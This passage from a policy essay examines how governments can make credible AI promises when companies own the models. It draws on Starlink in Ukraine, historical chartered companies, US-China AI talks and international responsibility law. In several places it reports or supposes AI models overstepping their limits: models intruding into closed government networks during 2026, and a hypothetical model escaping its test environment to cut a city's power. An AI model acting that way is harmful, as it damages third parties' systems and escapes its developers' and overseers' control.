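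But Ukraine attacked ships at Sevastopol with drone boats on October 29, and Russia responded mainly by suspending its part in a grain export agreement for a few days. Ukraine later sank or damaged much more of the Black Sea Fleet without provoking a nuclear attack. Musk probably overestimated the risk, although this doesn't prove that a larger surprise attack in September would have been safe. He also had to judge the risk without the intelligence available to a president.

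His refusal could do little to reassure Moscow in advance, because the public learned the details only a year later. In the first-strike model, a company's veto makes a rival less afraid of attack only if the rival knows about the veto and believes the company would use it. Eisenhower's instructions to his commanders had the same weakness because they were secret.

#### Who was in charge

Mykhailo Podolyak, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that Musk's decision had allowed Russian ships to keep firing missiles at Ukrainian cities and that civilians died as a result. But Ukraine had to keep using Starlink because it had no comparable replacement. The US government wanted a more reliable arrangement. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official, negotiated directly with Musk in October 2022, after reports that SpaceX had asked the Pentagon to take over the cost. In June 2023, the Pentagon announced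 a contract for Starlink in Ukraine. Isaacson reports that SpaceX also agreed to sell the military some equipment and services that Musk would no longer control.

After the Sevastopol story became public, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall said the military needed assurances that commercial systems would be available if it were to depend on them in operations. The Pentagon made much the same complaint about Anthropic in 2026.

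Allies remained unsure who made the decisions. In February 2025 Reuters reported that American negotiators, while pressing Ukraine for a minerals deal, had raised the possibility of cutting off its access to Starlink. Musk denied this. The next month he wrote that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse" if he turned Starlink off. Poland's foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, replied that Poland was paying for the service and would look for other suppliers if SpaceX proved unreliable. Musk said he would never turn it off, but European governments had already begun looking for alternatives.

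Russia has threatened privately owned satellites. In October 2022 Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian diplomat, told a United Nations committee that "quasi-civilian infrastructure" in space could be a legitimate target for retaliation. The White House answered that the United States would respond to any attack on American infrastructure. A Russian attack on an American company's satellites might therefore have brought the United States into the war, even if the government had not approved the operation that provoked the attack. Iran made a similar threat against American technology companies in 2026.

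#### How much a veto is worth

SpaceX had an effective veto because Ukraine had no other supplier. With several AI companies to choose from, a military could get around a refusal. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rival sees a 50 per cent chance that the American government will want to launch an attack that needs a private company's AI. If only one company can provide it, and the rival thinks it would refuse 40 per cent of the time, the chance of an attack falls to

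0.5 × 0.6 = 30 per cent.

If five companies could do the job, the attack would go ahead unless all five refused. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent, and the chance of an attack rises back to 49.5 per cent. Competition among AI companies therefore removes most of the restraint that one company's moral objections might provide, unless they all refuse for the same reason.

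Who runs the system matters as much as the number of suppliers. A company that runs a model on its own computers can refuse individual tasks or cut off a customer, as SpaceX could. Anthropic had no such power over the copies of Claude inside the military's closed systems. To keep a veto during a war, a company has to keep operating the system itself, which also makes its data centres more attractive targets.

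### How states took back delegated force

Governments once licensed private parties to fight as well as to make weapons. A privateer was a private ship that a government allowed to capture enemy merchant ships and keep much of what it seized. This gave rulers a cheap navy, but it could start quarrels they did not want. In 1793 the French envoy Edmond-Charles Genêt commissioned privateers in American ports to attack British shipping, although the United States was trying to stay out of the war between France and Britain. President Washington asked France to recall Genêt, and in 1794 Congress made it a crime to fit out such ships for a foreign power. The main European powers agreed to abolish privateering in 1856.

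Chartered companies had even more power. The British East India Company had its own army, governed territory and collected taxes, as Singh and Reuel (2025) note in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*. An act of 1784 put the company's political decisions under a government board but left its trade and property in the hands of shareholders. Britain then had a version of what people now call soft nationalization for more than seventy years, until the Crown took over the company's territories and army in 1858, after a huge rebellion in India.

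The Jameson Raid of 1895 shows how a private company could cause trouble between great powers. Cecil Rhodes's British South Africa Company governed what is now Zimbabwe under a royal charter. That December, about 500 men, mostly from the company's police, invaded the neighbouring Transvaal republic, hoping to start an uprising. They surrendered within days. The German emperor, Wilhelm II, congratulated the Transvaal's president on defeating them. This caused an outcry in Britain, and the British government prepared a naval squadron. The colonial secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, publicly condemned the raid, but historians still debate how much he knew beforehand. The German government had good reason to doubt that the company had acted alone.

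Britain took command of the company's armed police but did not nationalize the company, which continued to govern its territory until 1923. The equivalent for AI would be for a government to control how a system is used while leaving its ownership unchanged. That may be enough to prevent a private act of war, but the timing in these cases is discouraging, because governments usually tightened control only after a private force had embarrassed or endangered them.

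### Companies with mostly civilian customers

Grant reports that war materiel made up 54 per cent of Krupp's output in the financial year before the First World War. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million. Even if the Pentagon had spent all of it in one year, that would have been less than 2 per cent of the company's sales, which were running at about $14 billion a year by February 2026. An AI company like this does not need foreign wars or military exports to keep its engineers employed, so the War Department's old reason for encouraging arms exports mostly no longer applies. The company can also afford to refuse a military contract, though the government can still punish it by frightening its other customers.

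Civilian sales do not guarantee restraint, however. The Nye Committee found that many of the largest suppliers to the American armed forces, including General Electric and the chemical company du Pont, mainly served civilian markets. Du Pont's representatives still worked against proposed arms embargoes and took a close interest in arms control negotiations. The company had both its explosives sales and its commercial ties with foreign chemical makers to protect.

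AI companies can also profit from fear of a rival without selling weapons, because that fear can help them get electricity, permission to build data centres and lighter regulation from governments. Singh and Reuel report that Google and OpenAI asked the Trump administration to relax copyright restrictions on training data, partly to preserve America's lead in AI. Such lobbying is much milder than persuading Peru to buy submarines, and the companies' concern about China may be sincere. But companies that want these favours have a reason to describe the race as close and urgent, and Chinese officials can read what they publish.

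A company with many civilian customers also has a reputation to lose. Du Pont hated being called a "merchant of death". It still agreed in 1942 to build and run the Manhattan Project's plutonium works, but because of that label it insisted on a profit of only one dollar. After thousands of employees protested in 2018, Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage and promised not to build AI for weapons. It dropped that promise in February 2025.

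## Whether governments can make promises about systems that companies own

Companies can drop their promises, as Google did, so a rival state in a crisis would want a firmer promise from the government. But if a company owns the model, the government can promise only what the company will agree to or what the law lets officials enforce.

### Knowing, stopping, speaking and proving

To keep a promise about AI systems that companies own, a government would have to know what those companies had built and what their systems were doing. It would also have to be able to stop a system, speak for its owner, and prove to a suspicious rival that it was telling the truth.

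Washington's voluntary early-access system does not require companies to show officials models they use only in-house. Companies can also be unaware of what their own models have done. Anthropic took seven months to find one of the 2026 intrusions.

The export order of June 2026 barred only foreigners, so Anthropic's American employees could still have run the two models inside the company. An order to halt a training run would need another legal basis, which officials might have to find during a crisis.

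A president can truthfully tell Beijing that nobody in the government ordered an attack. Promising that no American company's model will ever enter a Chinese network is much riskier, because the president does not run the tests in which such intrusions happen.

Private ownership may make it easier for a government to prove that it is keeping a promise. A company can show its records to foreign investigators without revealing how an intelligence agency works, if the company is willing and its model is not used for secret work. A state laboratory would probably have to declassify its records first.

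| Task | Private control | State control | Private ownership with legal duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Know | Officials depend on what companies tell them | Leaders can demand any record, though secrecy may keep their diplomats ignorant | Companies must report, but may miss things themselves |
| Stop | Officials must persuade the company or stretch an old law | Leaders give an order | Officials give an order within limits set in advance |
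| Speak | The government can describe only its own intentions | The government can commit its laboratories | The government can commit companies to whatever the law enforces |
| Prove | Companies can open their records, or refuse | Records are probably classified | Officials can make companies open their records |

None of these arrangements would let a government promise how strangers will use weights that a developer has already published.

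The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows that governments can make international promises about privately owned facilities if the owners have legal duties. Members must pass laws that bind their own companies, declare commercial plants that handle certain chemicals, and admit international inspectors. American officials can get a warrant if a company refuses to let inspectors in, although the president can turn them away on national security grounds. Congress did not pass the necessary law until 1998, more than five years after the United States signed the convention, so a government that wants such powers in a crisis has to start legislating long before one begins.

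### The September agreement

In September 2026, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the American and Chinese governments made a more modest promise to talk about AI and warn each other of accidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese State Council listed the same two items but called the technology AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI and that the White House said both sides had agreed to use it. The difference in names may not matter much, but neither passage defines an incident.

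The first conversation about AI took place as part of that month's trade negotiations, according to a commerce ministry statement reported in Qin's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a reposted Chinese essay, says China had not made clear who would handle the hotline.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. If a company's model broke into a Chinese military network, Washington would have to choose which of the two channels to use for a warning. A finance official who received the warning might not know whom to call in the Chinese armed forces.

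Bessent gave out-of-control agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) as an example of the risks the two sides wanted to discuss, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). AI can also cause a dangerous incident while it is under human control. According to a CNN report retold by Huxiu, American special operations analysts used an AI chatbot in the spring of 2026 to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly reported that the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. Aircraft had already taken off for a boarding operation when a senior analyst rechecked the report and rejected it. The Pentagon declined to comment.

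If this account is right, the United States nearly boarded a Chinese ship because its own analysts trusted a chatbot. The company that made the chatbot may have known nothing about the incident. A rule requiring companies to report incidents would not have helped, and the Pentagon would have had to decide whether to tell Beijing about an embarrassing mistake that had done no harm.

### What Shenzhen added

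On November 10, Bessent said he expected the upcoming Shenzhen meeting to advance the dialogue. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted the two sides to share good ways of testing advanced models before release and of keeping humans in command. A week later, public statements still did not specify who would staff the incident channel, which incidents would qualify or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that, without shared criteria, a government could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

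Trump and Xi met on November 19. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), the report by China's state news agency, says that Xi called for cooperation against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The leaders also agreed to draw up an action plan for the US-China relationship as a whole, rather than for AI specifically. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC he and Xi favoured at least minimum guardrails for AI but had not discussed what those would be.

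The next day Trump went further and said that he and Xi had agreed to write AI safety rules together (Sputnik, *特朗普表示与习近平主席就制定人工智能领域的共同安全措施达成一致*, 2026). Bessent described a narrower understanding, that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). As of November 28, neither government had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

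A government can make Bessent's promise about AI that a company owns, because the promise concerns what the government's own armed forces do. It would not cover a company's model that entered a foreign network during a test. It would also be hard to check, since a rival cannot see whether a human approved a strike or how carefully that person considered the decision.

These accounts of the meeting describe no progress on the incident channel. The two governments appear not to have decided, or at least not to have published, who staffs it, what triggers an alert or whether companies must report to it. Governments can use a secret threshold between themselves, but companies need to see a reporting rule before they can follow it.

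### Would a state programme be easier to inspect?

Even a government with full power over its companies would have to convince its rival that it was keeping its promises. Political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in *Dual Use Deception* (2023) that how hard this is depends on how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how closely the technology is integrated into both the armed forces and the civilian economy.

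If military and civilian uses look alike, inspectors have to examine a site closely to catch cheating. If the technology is also highly integrated, they have to enter many workplaces, which exposes secrets unrelated to the agreement. A government may then prefer no agreement, because inspections would either miss too much or reveal too much.

Battleships were easy to recognise and had no commercial use, which helped the great powers to limit them in 1922. Aircraft were much harder to limit at the Geneva disarmament conference ten years later, because delegates feared that an airline's planes could carry bombs. Military AI is even harder to recognise and the technology has more commercial uses, because banks, hospitals and armies may all use the same chips and models.

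Suppose, using invented figures, that an agreement to limit military AI would be worth 30 to each country if inspectors could reliably catch cheating. Satellites reveal too little to catch it, and inspecting companies' models and records closely would expose secrets worth 40, so neither country signs. A separate state programme might change this if all the military work took place in one compound, which inspectors could visit without seeing the private data of millions of customers. If the visits exposed secrets worth only 15, an agreement would leave each country 15 better off.

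But the compound would hold the country's best military AI, so the secrets there might be worth far more than 40. Inspectors would also want to visit the private companies, whose commercial models might have military uses. Separating the programme would make the technology less integrated, but would not make military and civilian AI easier to tell apart.

A state can exploit this resemblance, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. After joining the 1972 treaty banning them, it hid much of its weapons programme inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organisation. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. State ownership helped the Soviet government use a whole civilian industry as cover.

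Private ownership caused a problem when the United States and Britain tried to settle concerns about biological weapons with Russia by exchanging visits. In 1994, Russian officials visited Pfizer plants in the United States. American drug companies later opposed plans for more intrusive international inspections, and in 2001 Washington rejected a draft inspection system partly to protect business secrets. AI companies would have similar reasons to object if a treaty let Chinese inspectors examine their models.

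A state AI programme that the government declared would probably be easier to inspect than AI spread across private companies, but a secret one would be easier to hide. Large private companies raise money, recruit and sell in public, which gives a rival state more evidence of their activities, but this doesn't reveal how a government uses their models in secret.

### Promising not to overwhelm others

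A country that expects to lead in AI could also try to reassure its rivals about what it would do after winning. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could show that it would not use AI to destroy another country's independence, which the paper calls "trampling". Patell and Guest argue that this approach deserves comparison with alternatives such as preserving a balance of AI capabilities, but they do not claim that it is the best way to avoid a preventive war.

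Like the analyst Paul Triolo, they think rivals may see American companies as closely tied to the state even if those companies are not. They cite Xiao's research on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind system that beat the best human players at Go. Chinese military researchers treated the achievement as an extension of American state power, although a private company owned the system. This is firmer evidence than Triolo offers, though it concerns only one system.

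#### Why such a promise is hard to believe

A government can make a promise believable by ensuring that it would suffer for breaking it, which political scientists call tying one's hands. For example, a president who publicly vowed to respect other countries' sovereignty could suffer politically for breaking the vow. But if an aggressive government valued world dominance at 1,000 and put the political damage at 50, it would make the vow and break it later. Patell and Guest call this the power shift problem. They also doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit.

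Intentions can change as well. The "type shift" problem is that a rival may trust the present American government but not the one in power when the technology arrives. Suppose the rival is 90 per cent sure that today's leaders are sincere, but sees a 30 per cent chance that less restrained leaders will have replaced them by then. If it also assumes that insincere leaders never improve, its confidence in the promise falls to 0.9 × 0.7, or 63 per cent. Companies have the same problem when they change chief executives.

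Patell and Guest think restraint becomes more feasible if the rival is uncertain about what AI can do and what Washington wants. The earlier calculation of when a preventive attack would pay supports this. The rival attacked a state programme because it saw a 70 per cent chance that the United States would use a successful project to coerce it. With the other figures unchanged, it would wait if that estimate fell below

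20 / (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.95 × 100) = 58 per cent.

American promises could therefore work without fully convincing the rival, because they would only need to lower its estimate by 12 percentage points. The same promises would fail if the estimate started at 95 per cent.

#### Which measures need power over companies

The government could carry out many of the measures in *Demonstrating Restraint* without new power over AI companies. These include diplomacy, changes to the personnel and procedures that govern the state's use of AI, and reforms to war powers. For instance, Congress could require the military to get its approval before using AI in a major attack on a nuclear power. This rule would apply whether the military built the model itself or bought it from a company.

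Other measures affect how the systems work. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that set out how a developer wants its model to behave. A company could do this voluntarily, but it might write different rules for a military version or drop the sovereignty rules from its next model. To promise a rival that the rules would remain, the government would need a contract or law requiring them, and it would also have to accept limits on its own use of the models.

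If suppliers must accept the Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use", they can't limit how the military uses their models, and their rules are less likely to reassure anyone abroad. The two restrictions that Anthropic kept would have done little to protect China anyway.

Patell and Guest call measures that put trampling out of reach "foreclosure guarantees". Such a guarantee would do more than a promise to reassure a rival that doubted American intentions, because it would still work if those intentions changed. Hardware that prevents a developer from training models with certain abilities would require power over chip companies and data centres. Patell and Guest consider some ideas speculative, such as holding something in escrow or making a capability degrade automatically. If these depended on a company's weights or computers, the government would need the company's consent or legal power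 over it.

A state programme would make these technical measures easier to order. But the government that ordered them could also remove them, so a rival would still want a way to check that they were in place.

### When a state answers for a company

International law does not usually treat a private company's acts as acts of its home state. The United Nations' International Law Commission set out the general rules in 2001. A state is responsible for its own officials and armed forces, and for private parties that exercise governmental authority. It is also responsible for people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control, and for conduct it later adopts as its own.

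The test of control is strict. In 1986, the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, but it did not treat all their abuses as American acts. That would have required proof that the US government had effective control of the operations in which the abuses occurred. A government that only bought an AI company's products or owned part of the company would be even further from meeting this test.

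A state's responsibility for what an AI model does depends more on who was using the model than on who owned it. If an army runs a privately owned model and the model exceeds its instructions, the state would probably be responsible, because a state answers for its armed forces even when they exceed their authority. The state usually would not be responsible if the company ran the same model in its own test.

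A state can be responsible for failing to act. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after mines in its waters damaged two British warships and killed 44 sailors. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships, though it did not find that Albania had laid them. Governments disagree about how far a similar duty binds them in cyberspace. If such a duty applies, a government that learns of a company's dangerous test and does nothing is in a worse legal position than one that never asked. Reporting requirements give officials the information they need to prevent harm, but also make it harder for them to plead ignorance.

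#### The rule for outer space

Space law is much stricter about private companies. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for states, while the United States wanted to let companies operate there. Their compromise, Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, makes a state responsible for its "national activities" in space even if a private company carries them out. The company's activities also require the state's "authorization and continuing supervision".

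China has used this rule to complain about an American company. In December 2021, it told the United Nations that its space station had moved twice that year to avoid SpaceX's Starlink satellites, and it reminded other countries of their responsibility for private activities in space. The American government answered on SpaceX's behalf, saying that neither encounter had met its criteria for an emergency collision warning, so it had not needed to send one. China replied that it had e-mailed the American side several times and received no answer.

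The treaty had settled which government was responsible for the company. But the two countries still had no reliable contact and no agreed threshold for issuing a warning, and their AI channel appears to lack both.

A similar rule for AI would give governments a strong reason to supervise their companies, and a victim would know which government to hold responsible. But rocket launches are few and easy to see, while people use AI models billions of times a day. It would also be hard to decide which activities were national. An American company's model could cause damage while running in a Gulf data centre for a Brazilian customer, and each of the three governments could say that another was responsible.

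### A worked example: the denial

EconoTimes reports that in June 2026 an OpenAI model entered parts of an Australian government statistics service that were closed to the public. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the model accessed individual patients' records.

A worse accident could happen during a standoff over Taiwan. An American company's model might leave its test environment, enter the network of a Chinese electricity company and delete control software, cutting off a city's power for six hours. Chinese investigators would trace the intrusion to the United States, and Washington would deny any involvement.

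Suppose Chinese leaders initially think it equally likely that Washington ordered the intrusion and that it was an accident. They expect an innocent government to deny it every time and a guilty one to deny it 95 per cent of the time. After the denial, the probability that Washington ordered it is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) = 49 per cent,

so the denial has achieved almost nothing.

Washington then offers to provide the company's records within a day. Suppose an innocent government would produce convincing records 70 per cent of the time, and a guilty one could forge them 10 per cent of the time. The probability of guilt falls to 12 per cent if the records arrive and rises to 74 per cent if they do not. Offering proof is dangerous for a government that cannot make the company provide it, because Beijing may take the company's refusal or poor record-keeping as a sign of guilt.

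An early warning would help more. Suppose an innocent government had a 50 per cent chance of alerting Beijing before Chinese investigators traced the intrusion, and a guilty one had only a 5 per cent chance. An alert would then reduce the probability of guilt from 50 to 9 per cent before Washington had produced any records. But Washington could send an alert only if the company had already discovered the accident and reported it.

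#### Compensation and retaliation

Under the general rules, China would have to show that American officials had ordered or controlled the intrusion, or had known about it and failed to act. A rule like Article VI would make the United States responsible even if its denial was true. Washington could then deny ordering the intrusion and still pay for the damage without appearing to confess.

The same rule that would make compensation easier to claim would also give China a stronger legal basis for retaliating. A wronged state may respond with countermeasures, which are acts short of force that would otherwise be unlawful, but only against the state responsible. Disrupting an American government network in response to the blackout would probably be unlawful if the blackout was legally just a company's accident. If the United States was responsible, China might do so lawfully, as long as it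 first demanded redress and its response was proportionate.

Compensation can also help repair relations without settling the facts. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The US government apologised, blamed faulty targeting information and later agreed to pay $4.5 million to the victims and their families and $28 million for damage to the building. Many Chinese people still do not believe it was an accident, even though the US government directly controlled the aircraft and could investigate its own mistake.
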